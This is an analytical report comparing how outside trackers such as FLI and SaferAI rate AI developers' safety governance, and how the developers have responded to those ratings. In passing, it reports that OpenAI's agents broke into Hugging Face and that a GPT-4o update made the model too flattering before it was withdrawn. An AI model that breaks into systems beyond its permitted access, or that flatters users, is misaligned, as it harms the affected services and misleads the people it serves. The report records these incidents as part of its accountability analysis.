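- **December 2025 and March 2026:** xAI differs by 1.5 ranks, Google DeepMind by 2 and Meta by 0.5, so the sum is 2.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 6.5, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6.5)/120 = 0.675.

After correcting for tied ranks, the correlation between FLI's and SaferAI's rankings drops from about 0.97 in the summer of 2025, which is almost perfect agreement, to about 0.67 some months later. Using FLI's July 2026 grades with SaferAI's March figures lowers it further, to 0.60.

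Five companies are far too few to support much of a conclusion. They can be ranked in only 120 ways, and 21 of those rankings correlate at 0.60 or higher with any given ranking. Two raters who ranked the companies at random would therefore agree at least that well more than one time in six.

Small changes in the scores also have large effects on the correlations. FLI's July 2025 edition gave a number beside each letter grade, 1.85 for xAI and 1.7 for OpenAI, although both count as a C-. Using the numbers instead of the letters puts xAI ahead of OpenAI and lowers the correlation from 0.97 to 0.90. SaferAI's March figures put xAI one point above Meta, and swapping those two would raise the 0.60 correlation to 0.70.

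The moderate overall correlation of 0.60 also does not show where the two trackers disagree. Both trackers' most recent results rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. FLI's July 2026 results then rank Google DeepMind third, Meta fourth and xAI fifth, while SaferAI's put those three in the reverse order, so Meta is fourth in both.

The near-perfect match of July 2025 was also partly a coincidence. At the time, FLI's governance grades still reflected lobbying, which SaferAI's governance criteria don't cover. FLI's panel gave xAI credit for chief executive Elon Musk's support of California's SB 1047. SaferAI ranked xAI well for other reasons, including the company's promise to name an owner for each risk.

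In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped giving xAI governance credit for Musk's support. Google DeepMind moved up in FLI's grades as its SaferAI score fell. The drop in the correlation between the two trackers' ratings is therefore weak evidence that the companies changed how they make decisions.

### Agreement based on shared evidence

The trackers borrow from one another, so when several agree, they are not independent sources. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrows the most. For its July 2025 edition, it imported SaferAI's assessment of the companies' frameworks. Since December 2025, it has used SaferAI's indicators, but its own panel has done the scoring. For the July 2026 edition, FLI also drew on the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, which SaferAI provided.

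FLI's staff built their record of safety research from AI Lab Watch's list, adding newer papers and companies the list had left out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported FLI's research on whistleblowing policies. SaferAI borrows less from other groups, but its study cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework.

Sharing evidence saves work, and a second group may catch the first group's mistakes, but it also makes agreement between the groups weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a careful reader misunderstands one rule in ten. If two people read the frameworks separately and make unrelated mistakes, both will misunderstand about one rule in a hundred. If the second person works from the first person's notes without checking them, both will misunderstand one rule in ten, though their agreement will look just as convincing.

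FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade the Safety Frameworks domain, but not Governance and Accountability. As the table shows, FLI's grades are closer to SaferAI's scores in the domain where they share evidence.

| FLI's July 2026 grades | SaferAI's March 2026 scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | Overall framework score | 0.90 |
| Governance and Accountability | Risk governance | 0.60 |

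This pattern could be due to shared evidence, or to FLI's framework domain and SaferAI's rating covering the same subject. With five companies, the difference could also be chance. Whatever the cause, the 0.90 is weaker confirmation than the other figure, because FLI's reviewers worked partly from SaferAI's material.

Shared indicators have another drawback. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. If several AI trackers use SaferAI's checklist, a company can improve its position with all of them at once by writing its framework to suit the checklist. A tracker with different criteria might show that nothing else at the company had changed.

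Agreement between trackers is still useful when readers can check the underlying fact. For example, SaferAI, FLI and METR all show how little Google DeepMind reveals about who makes its decisions. All three rely on what the company has published, so together they count as only one piece of evidence. That evidence is still solid, because anyone can open the company's framework and see that it names no one.

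## How far the codes can be trusted: silence, outdated entries and rewritten documents

When a company's documents don't cover a question, SaferAI and FLI's staff score the missing information as zero. FLI's reviewers have no such rule, and they disagreed about how to judge companies with neither published policies nor reported retaliation.

### Scoring what a company doesn't publish

DeepSeek's lack of disclosure helped its governance score in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it 1.35 grade points, compared with 1.0 for Google DeepMind and 0.85 for Meta. Google and Meta had published parts of their whistleblowing policies, while DeepSeek had published nothing. But reviewers marked Google DeepMind and Meta down for lobbying against AI rules and for past retaliation, and DeepSeek's entry on retaliation was "None". By July 2026 DeepSeek had fallen to an F, behind both companies,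 and the Future of Life Institute criticised it for having no clear whistleblowing channel "even absent reported incidents".

The best argument for the harsher treatment is that companies with good practices have an incentive to publish them. Suppose three companies deserve 80, 50 and 20 points, and readers give each silent company the average for all the silent ones, which starts at 50. The best company publishes its practices to score higher. The average of the other two is 35, so the middle company publishes as well, and only the worst stays silent. Silence is then good evidence of poor practice. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen, however good it is.

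The argument for scoring silence as zero assumes that publishing carries little risk and that companies care about the grade. But a detailed framework can expose a company to fines in California, and DeepSeek has shown no sign of caring what FLI thinks. Judging by FLI's whistleblowing scores from two editions, zero is also a poor estimate of what a silent company does.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Rise | What FLI's staff could use |
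|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 | Parts of a policy, then survey answers too |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 | Parts of a policy, then the full text |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | Parts of a policy in 2025; Meta answered the 2026 survey |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | The full policy both times |

OpenAI's policy was public in both years, so its rise must come from better provisions, fuller answers or more lenient scoring. Google's rise was more than twice as large. If the same influences account for 1.8 points of Google's rise, the remaining two points or so probably reflect what Google had not disclosed in 2025. Google may also have improved its policy in the meantime, so this is a rough estimate.

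Zeros affect SaferAI's governance scores even more. Stelling and colleagues found no mention in Google DeepMind's framework of the practices covered by eight of the 20 governance criteria, and those eight carry 42% of the governance weight. The company scores 12% if it does none of these things, 33% if it deserves half marks on them and 54% if it deserves full marks. Full marks are far-fetched, but Anthropic leads the study with 49%, so much of the gap between the two companies depends on how a coder scores practices that a framework doesn't mention.

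A zero is the right score when a criterion covers public commitments, such as a promise to pause, and the company has published none. But a company may have internal auditors without mentioning them, so its silence is very weak evidence that it has none. A tracker could therefore publish separate marks for disclosure and practice, and leave the practice mark blank where it has no evidence. DeepSeek would still get an F for disclosure, so it couldn't avoid a bad mark by staying silent, but readers would no longer take the F as a finding that it has no governance.

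### What China's rules leave out of the entry

DeepSeek's entry also omits the Chinese government's power over its releases. The July 2025 index notes that since August 2023, AI services offered to the public in China have had to pass a government-supervised security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators may also run their own tests. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Chinese companies therefore have less reason to regulate themselves, and conceded that its method is "rather Western-centric". This limitation matters even more when judging who holds decision authority, because a regulator that can withhold approval can stop a launch.

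This is only a partial excuse. The assessment doesn't apply to services sold only to other businesses. Companies prepare for it with a draft national standard that lists 29 security risks. A version from February 2024 mentioned frontier risks, but the one FLI consulted in 2025 did not. A regulator could apparently approve a model without asking whether it helps people build weapons. In 2026, FLI's panel called it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

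FLI's contrast between China and the United States is also out of date. In July 2025 FLI could write that the United States had no comparable rules for frontier AI, but California has since passed SB 53. If regulation excused silence in China, it would now excuse some silence in California too, except that SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. A fair entry on DeepSeek would list the regulator's power and mark the internal decision-maker as unknown.

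### xAI's lapsed status

An outdated entry is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like evidence. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, according to the Nevada records that MediaPost cites in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) still counted xAI among the AI companies with that legal form, and so did FLI's July 2025 evidence sheet. The sheet listed as an advantage that Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but that safeguard had not applied to xAI for fourteen months.

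The error probably helped xAI's governance grade of C-, but only slightly. Reviewers wrote that xAI "has not yet demonstrated how that structure translates into meaningful safety governance". They gave significant weight to companies' advocacy, and Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 counted in xAI's favour. Still, xAI's score of 1.85 was only 0.15 above the minimum for a C-. If reviewers weighted the domain's five indicators equally, xAI would have dropped to a D+ if the correct entry had lowered its legal structure score by more than 0.75 grade points (5 × 0.15), which might well have happened to an ordinary company.

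FLI's staff could have caught the mistake by searching Nevada's business register on the day they stopped collecting evidence. A coder who finds such an error later should correct the old edition and flag the grade it affected. Otherwise, the correction looks like a recent change. A reader who saw xAI's governance grade fall in December 2025 would naturally assume that its legal structure had weakened since July, when it had changed more than a year before.

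xAI's framework entry has a similar problem. FLI's July 2026 edition summarised the version from August 2025, but xAI (2025) issued a newer framework on 31 December. xAI (2026) followed it with another, dated 30 June, that adds large-scale manipulation to the risks in the August text. The finding that xAI names nobody to decide on releases describes the August text, and a coder should check it against both successors before repeating it.

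### Anthropic's founders and the entry marked "Same"

FLI's 2026 entry on Anthropic's structure repeats its July 2025 text, which covers the Long-Term Benefit Trust's growing power over the board but doesn't mention any special voting power for the founders.

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Fortune reported that month that the trust elects a majority of the board, and that a company held by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away most of their equity without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. FLI's entry omits this company, now Anthropic's most powerful voter, because FLI stopped collecting evidence in June.

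A coder should add the founders' company to the entry, including what it votes on and what would end its control, and record the trust's majority as a power the trust has now. It is harder to decide whether the grade should rise or fall. The founders' votes can protect expensive safety work from impatient investors. They also protect the founders from shareholders who think the company is taking too many risks, and one founder, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive with the final say on releases. Two separate codes would handle this better than one, because other shareholders can hardly overrule management any more, but directors chosen by the trust still can.

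The coder would also need to check whether the founders' votes count when stockholders change the trust's powers. If they do, investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, so they can no longer use the "kill switch" that Fortune described in June on their own. SaferAI's ratings wouldn't reflect any of this, because they are based on safety frameworks, not share filings.

An entry marked "same as last year" would be more trustworthy if it included the date someone last checked it. Some events, such as a merger, a restructuring or a stock market listing, should trigger a new check before the next edition.

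### A new framework or a new reading?

SaferAI's score for a company can change because the company rewrote its framework or because SaferAI read the same words differently. Anthropic's framework stayed the same between the July 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute lists and the later study, but five of its 20 governance scores changed by 25 points each. Three rose and two fell, so its governance total moved only from 48% to 49%. OpenAI's framework didn't change either, yet its score for people who can challenge management fell from 75% to 50%. A 25-point change in one score is therefore weak evidence that anything happened at the company.

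Google DeepMind and xAI rewrote their frameworks between the two rounds. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the old and new wording and on the reasons Stelling and colleagues give in their appendix.

| Score | July 2025 | Study's appendix | What happened to the text | Likely cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: committee that advises management | 90% | 10% | The names of three councils disappeared | The framework |
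| Google DeepMind: oversight body outside the board | 50% | 10% | The same names disappeared | Mostly the framework |
| xAI: owners for each risk | 75% | 25% | A list of three areas, each with an owner, disappeared | Mostly judgment |
| xAI: procedures after an incident | 75% | 50% | "Would" became "may" | The framework |
| xAI: external auditors | 50% | 10% | A promise of outside testing disappeared | The framework |
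| xAI: internal audit | 0% | 10% | A promise to review its own compliance stayed | Judgment |

Google DeepMind's 80-point fall is far larger than any change that re-reading made to Anthropic's scores. The coders still believed that the company had "a large number of councils" advising management, but they marked it down because its framework no longer identified them.

A second reason the oversight score fell is that the coders now object that Google DeepMind doesn't make clear whether its bodies advise or oversee. This was just as unclear when the framework named them, yet SaferAI had apparently given the same three councils credit under both headings, so its original 50% was probably too generous. Together the two falls lowered Google DeepMind's governance score by 6.7 points, and small rises elsewhere added 1.9, which explains the drop from 16% to 12%.

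In xAI's case, the earlier score is the doubtful one. In a February draft, xAI (2025) said it would "intend to designate risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control. In the version issued on 20 August, xAI (2025) promises only to "integrate the approach of designating risk owners". SaferAI's coder gave the August wording 25% because it sounds like an intention and doesn't specify which roles are responsible for which risks. But the draft also stated only an intention and named no roles. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and AI Lab Watch notes in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI never implemented it.

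Removing the three areas made the promise vaguer, but Stelling and colleagues don't list the change to the passage on risk owners among the edits that lowered xAI's scores.

When a company updated its framework, SaferAI's team re-scored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This keeps scores comparable across companies, but not from one year to the next. Comparing years would require one coder to score the old and new versions side by side, reading the criteria the same way. Companies could help by publishing their reasons for each change, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues found no such explanation for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, and without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects something the company learned or just weakens a commitment.

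### Whether good ratings predict good conduct

An accurate, up-to-date code can still be a poor predictor of what a company will do. In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Daines, Gow and Larcker compared commercial ratings of American companies' governance with later outcomes such as restated accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and stock returns. The ratings predicted these outcomes far less well than the rating firms claimed. One firm, RiskMetrics, also advised shareholders how to vote, and its governance ratings had little or no relation to that advice.

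Stelling and colleagues do not compare AI developers' commitments with their practice. They leave that to future work, and suggest using model reports, case studies and interviews.

A single code is easy to check by hand. In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI 75% for reporting publicly on its risks, the same as OpenAI and more than Anthropic's 50%. That month, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. One failure doesn't discredit a rating system, but a proper test would have to count such cases for every company and promise.

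Counting published incidents would make the most open companies look the most dangerous, because outsiders know about many incidents only because companies disclose them, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Promises with a clear deadline, such as a commitment to publish test results when a model is released, are a better measure because anyone can check whether the company kept them.

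The small number of companies also makes it hard to tell whether a rating predicts conduct. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and only five of those have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with any given rating. Chance would therefore be an unlikely explanation only if the rating matched the order of conduct exactly, or with a single neighbouring pair swapped. With the twelve companies in SaferAI's study, a correlation of about 0.5 would be enough. But several of the twelve build less capable models, so they may never have had to act on their promises to hold back a dangerous one.

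## How developers have responded to being rated

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its index partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Most of the large developers now answer its questionnaire, and a few dispute their ratings in the press. OpenAI had the harshest response to outside critics, though not over a grade. In 2025 it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the Midas Project and a group led by one of FLI's reviewers.

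### Who answers the questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* already included a company survey. That edition covered six companies, according to Hardin's *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (2024).

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Share answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI; others unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | 3 of 7 (43%) |
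| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The 2024 entry is an inference. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI had failed to respond "for the first time since the first edition", which implies that xAI had taken part from the start.

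FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in the survey and that more than half now took part. "It shows that they care," he said. Nearly all of the growth came between July and December 2025, when the number of respondents among the seven companies in all three of the latest editions rose from three to five. Meta then joined and xAI dropped out, so the number stayed at five. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI added later, have never replied.

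Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that in December 2025 Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered FLI's questions. Seven months later, xAI was the only one. Not answering can't explain much of xAI's F for governance in that edition, because FLI's staff reused the company's earlier answers on whistleblowing.

### What the answers revealed

FLI publishes the replies in full, and some of them contain facts about authority that are hard to find elsewhere.

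Anthropic disclosed that it has a public policy for employees who want to report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an internal one that covers breaches of the law, company policies and Anthropic's standards more broadly. Outsiders who grade the public policy are therefore grading only part of the system. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that in February 2026 it had given staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation without making an accusation.

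Meta's channel for reporting violations of its safety framework was still incomplete in spring 2026. The company wrote in its reply that it "is developing further protocols" for such reports.

OpenAI's most important answer was that outside testers examined GPT-5.5 before its public release in April 2026 but finished only after OpenAI had made the model broadly available to its own staff. Their findings could still have affected the public launch, but not the decision on internal use. FLI's panel then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI also has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeds the level of risk OpenAI considers unacceptable.

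The survey also asked how far each company had implemented its safety framework:

| Company | Its own description |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published |

FLI asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to name the missing parts and give a timeline. Anthropic and Meta left this question blank. OpenAI's answer is the most surprising, because its framework was a year old and already in use for release decisions. OpenAI may have been more candid than the others. A company will look worse if it interprets "fully implemented" more strictly than others do.

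OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered that they keep the final say over what their model reports include about outside tests. OpenAI lets evaluators publish separately in some cases, but it must approve results from before a model's release. It pointed out that METR had published such a report and had found that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions.

Z.ai, which got an F for governance, claimed the most complete emergency arrangements. It ticked all five items on FLI's list, including a named incident commander, a duty roster and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI instead cited its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. An actual withdrawal is better evidence than a completed checklist, though OpenAI didn't identify who had ordered it.

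In the appendix, the answer in OpenAI's column about whether the company released the same model version it tested refers to "3.1 Pro", a Google model. It repeats Google DeepMind's answer word for word, so FLI evidently pasted it into the wrong place. Anyone who quoted it as OpenAI's answer would attribute a Google practice to OpenAI.

### What companies tell reporters

Companies have been much less forthcoming in the press, where their statements rarely mention governance.

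| Type of response | Company | Rating | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Google DeepMind | SaferAI, July 2025 | The report leaves out some of its safety efforts |
| Dispute over method | Mistral | FLI, July 2026 | The approach penalises open models |
| Reassurance | OpenAI | FLI, December 2025 | It invests heavily in safety and tests rigorously |
| Reassurance | Google DeepMind | FLI, December 2025 | Its safety and governance keep pace with its models |
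| Dismissal | xAI | FLI, December 2025 | "Legacy media lies" |
| Silence | Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai | FLI, December 2025 | No reply to Reuters |

The December 2025 entries come mainly from a Reuters report, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025). xAI's reply to Reuters appeared to be automatic, so it probably reflects the company's attitude to journalists more than its view of the index. xAI had answered FLI's survey for that edition, as had Anthropic and Z.ai, which did not reply to Reuters. A company's silence in the press is therefore a poor sign of whether it cooperates with its raters.

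Google DeepMind complained, Semafor reported, that SaferAI's rating left out relevant evidence. That is true, since SaferAI reads only safety frameworks. FLI's evidence sheets also cover the company's research and model reports, so they are a fair test of whether the missing evidence would have helped. It does help the company's overall result, since FLI ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta and SaferAI doesn't. But it makes no difference on decision authority, because even with this material FLI's panel couldn't tell which body at the company can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

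The timing also weakens Google DeepMind's complaint that a rater had overlooked its work. A month earlier, the company had missed the June deadline for answering 34 questions that a different rater, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had sent it on 28 May 2025. Google DeepMind has answered FLI's survey ever since, and the extra information raised its whistleblowing score considerably.

OpenAI told Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, that it tests its models "both internally and with independent experts". Its later survey answers support this and list the British and American governments' AI institutes among its testers. But the statement leaves out that staff across the company might be using a model before those experts have finished.

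Only Mistral made a substantive argument about the rating method. It publishes its models' weights, and it told Axios that its business customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

The objection has some merit. One of FLI's indicators covers whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. Another covers watermarks, which users of an open model can often remove. But if indicators counted equally, each would contribute 1/54 of the total. Raising Mistral from an F to an A on both would add about 0.15 points (2 × 4.0/54), taking its score from 0.33 to 0.48, which is still an F.

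Openness doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance either. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy and name the person who approves releases whether or not it publishes its weights. Customers may control how they use an open model, but Mistral alone decides whether to release it. It can't take the weights back afterward, so if anything, it matters more who makes that decision.

OpenAI raised a narrower objection in its survey response. FLI had asked which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, with boxes for dismissal, demotion, pay cuts and so on. OpenAI replied that its policy forbids retaliation, and that "notwithstanding the way this question is worded", the law already counts such acts as retaliation. The objection is reasonable because a general ban may protect an employee as well as a list does, though a list is easier for an employee to understand without a lawyer.

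### Whether ratings have changed conduct

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He gave Axios no examples, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. In December, according to Kulp, he had cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed steps each company could take to raise its scores "with relatively modest effort". Several required only a document, and whether companies took the steps is a rough test of how they respond to being rated.

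| What FLI asked for in July 2025 | Company | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A full public whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published for violations of its safety framework |
| | Google DeepMind | Only a general code of conduct is public |
| | Meta | Policy still private, with a public summary |
| | xAI | No new information for FLI |
| A public safety framework | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Not published |
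| | DeepSeek | Not published |

One of six companies did roughly what FLI asked. Publishing an existing policy takes very little effort, so this result is weak support for the theory that grades put pressure on companies. Zhipu AI had even promised its framework at the Seoul summit.

Anthropic's policy is the best case for an effect, but other pressures were acting at the same time.

| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
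|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Press | Vox reports on OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements |
| 17 July 2025 | Rating | FLI and SaferAI publish their results on the same day |
| 2 August 2025 | Law | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 20 August 2025 | Company | xAI issues its final framework |
| 29 September 2025 | Law | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Rating | FLI publishes its next edition, with Anthropic's policy still only promised |
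| 1 January 2026 | Law | SB 53 takes effect |
| Early 2026 | Company | Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is public |
| April 2026 | Company | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issue new frameworks |
| 28 May 2026 | Company | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 2 August 2026 | Law | The European Commission gains power to enforce the EU duties |

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, which SB 53 doesn't require. Both FLI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign had called for publication. Ratings probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside Anthropic can separate their effect from the campaign's.

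OpenAI published its policy more in response to the press than to ratings. It was the first of these companies to publish one, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that it did so only after reporters had exposed its restrictions on former staff.

Developers most likely wrote the new frameworks because of legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute itself links the frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the rules in both places. Raters had marked Meta down for vagueness, and its new framework names the executives who approve a release, but preparing for regulators could also explain that change.

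Ratings have done even less to preserve promises that are hard to keep. By July 2026, after four editions of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. A company that paused could lose its lead over competitors, and the prospect of a slightly lower letter grade is unlikely to outweigh that risk.

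Research on older ratings suggests that a poor score can prompt a company to improve. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies whose environmental record a prominent social rating agency had assessed. The agency had expanded to companies it had not covered before, so they could compare newly rated companies with unrated ones. Companies with poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than the others did. The effect was stronger where improvement cost less and where the industry was heavily regulated.

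If the same were true of AI, the lowest-scoring companies in FLI's index should have raised their scores the most. Seven companies have scores from both July 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
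| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The top three companies gained an average of 0.15 points and the bottom four gained 0.01. Without xAI, the bottom group's average gain is 0.21, so which group gained more depends on whether that one company is included. FLI also changed its indicators and part of its panel during the year.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that Chatterji and Toffel could measure pollution separately from the ratings, while no independent measure exists of how carefully an AI company makes its launch decisions. A higher score may therefore reflect better conduct or merely more disclosure. Chatterji and Toffel's finding about regulation may be more useful, because it suggests that ratings and laws can reinforce each other, in which case both may have contributed to a new framework.

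Gains in developers' scores can fade. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models and practices. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer improved significantly. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

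Scores fell partly because Stanford rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. Participation is easier to compare, because stricter indicators don't stop a company from submitting a report. The share of companies contacted by Stanford that participated fell from 74% to 30%.

Even that figure overstates the decline in participation. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, all of which had also done so the year before. If they were 30% of those contacted, Stanford must have approached about 23 companies. Of the nine companies it scored in both years, only Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting. The larger failure was in recruitment, since no company new to the index sent a report. Anthropic's absence is odd because it answered FLI's survey around the same time. Raters may be competing for companies' limited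 patience with questionnaires.

### Writing for the rubric

A rating can also lead a company to change its documents but not its practices. FLI gives each company recommendations that would raise its score, and SaferAI publishes its criteria and weights. This is fair to the companies, but it also makes it easier to write a document that scores well.

SaferAI's weights show how much a few paragraphs could be worth. Suppose a company scores 0% for a board risk committee, for an oversight body outside the board and for a management risk committee. If it described all three well enough to earn 75%, its overall rating would rise by about five points:

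0.75 × (2.5 + 2.5 + 1.6) = 4.95

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, a rise from 20% to 25% would have moved Google DeepMind past G42 into third place. The new bodies could be powerless, with members who never say no to the chief executive.

There is little sign so far that the largest developers write their frameworks to please raters. Google DeepMind and xAI both deleted passages that had earned them high marks from SaferAI, which makes no sense if they were trying to score well. G42 is more likely to have written for its raters, because SaferAI helped write its framework, but an outsider couldn't distinguish that from SaferAI helping the company adopt good practices.

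Writing a policy to fit a rubric isn't always bad. A company that copies a promise from a checklist has still made the promise, and under SB 53 it can be fined for breaking it. The danger is greatest when a document scores well and nobody checks whether the company follows it. In the clearest example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called Meta's whistleblowing scores reasonable but found that the company was undermining them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. FLI caught this because it judges a company's record as well as its policy.

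### OpenAI's subpoenas

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Midas Project, which had helped produce the OpenAI Files that June, and Encode, which campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several organisations began opposing the company's restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Companies in a lawsuit can seek evidence from outsiders, and a group that files a brief can expect some questions about its backers.

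The recipients objected to how much information OpenAI demanded. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that he would readily have answered a question about funding from Musk, but that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The group had already stated on the OpenAI Files website that it had no funding from Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53.

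The request about SB 53 is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. The state bill covered safety frameworks and whistleblowers, and OpenAI would soon have to obey it as law, but it had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair didn't seem great and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career.

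Calvin refused to hand over the documents. The subpoenas did not stop either campaign. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the attorneys general won their concessions from OpenAI the following month. But Johnston said that insurers had declined to cover the Midas Project afterwards. A large company can withstand years of litigation, while several of the groups that track AI developers have only a handful of people, and AI Lab Watch was one man. A tracker that expects a subpoena may also find it harder to promise confidentiality to former employees.

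The affair also creates a problem for FLI, which selects reviewers for their lack of conflicts of interest. Encode's founder and president, Sneha Revanur, was on the panel that graded OpenAI in July 2025, before the subpoenas became public, and on the panels for both editions since. Leading a group that has been in a legal dispute with one of the graded companies looks very much like a conflict, and Revanur's biography in the July 2026 edition of FLI's index doesn't mention the dispute.

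The published grades show no sign that FLI retaliated against OpenAI over the subpoenas. OpenAI's governance grade rose from C- to C+ in the first edition after them, then slipped to C. The grades also show no sign of bias in Musk's favour. His company now has an F, although, as Kachwala noted, he supported FLI in its early years.

But individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Revanur graded OpenAI's governance. The panel is so small that one reviewer can change the published grade. FLI could remove the doubt by having Revanur not grade OpenAI, or by also publishing OpenAI's grades with hers left out.
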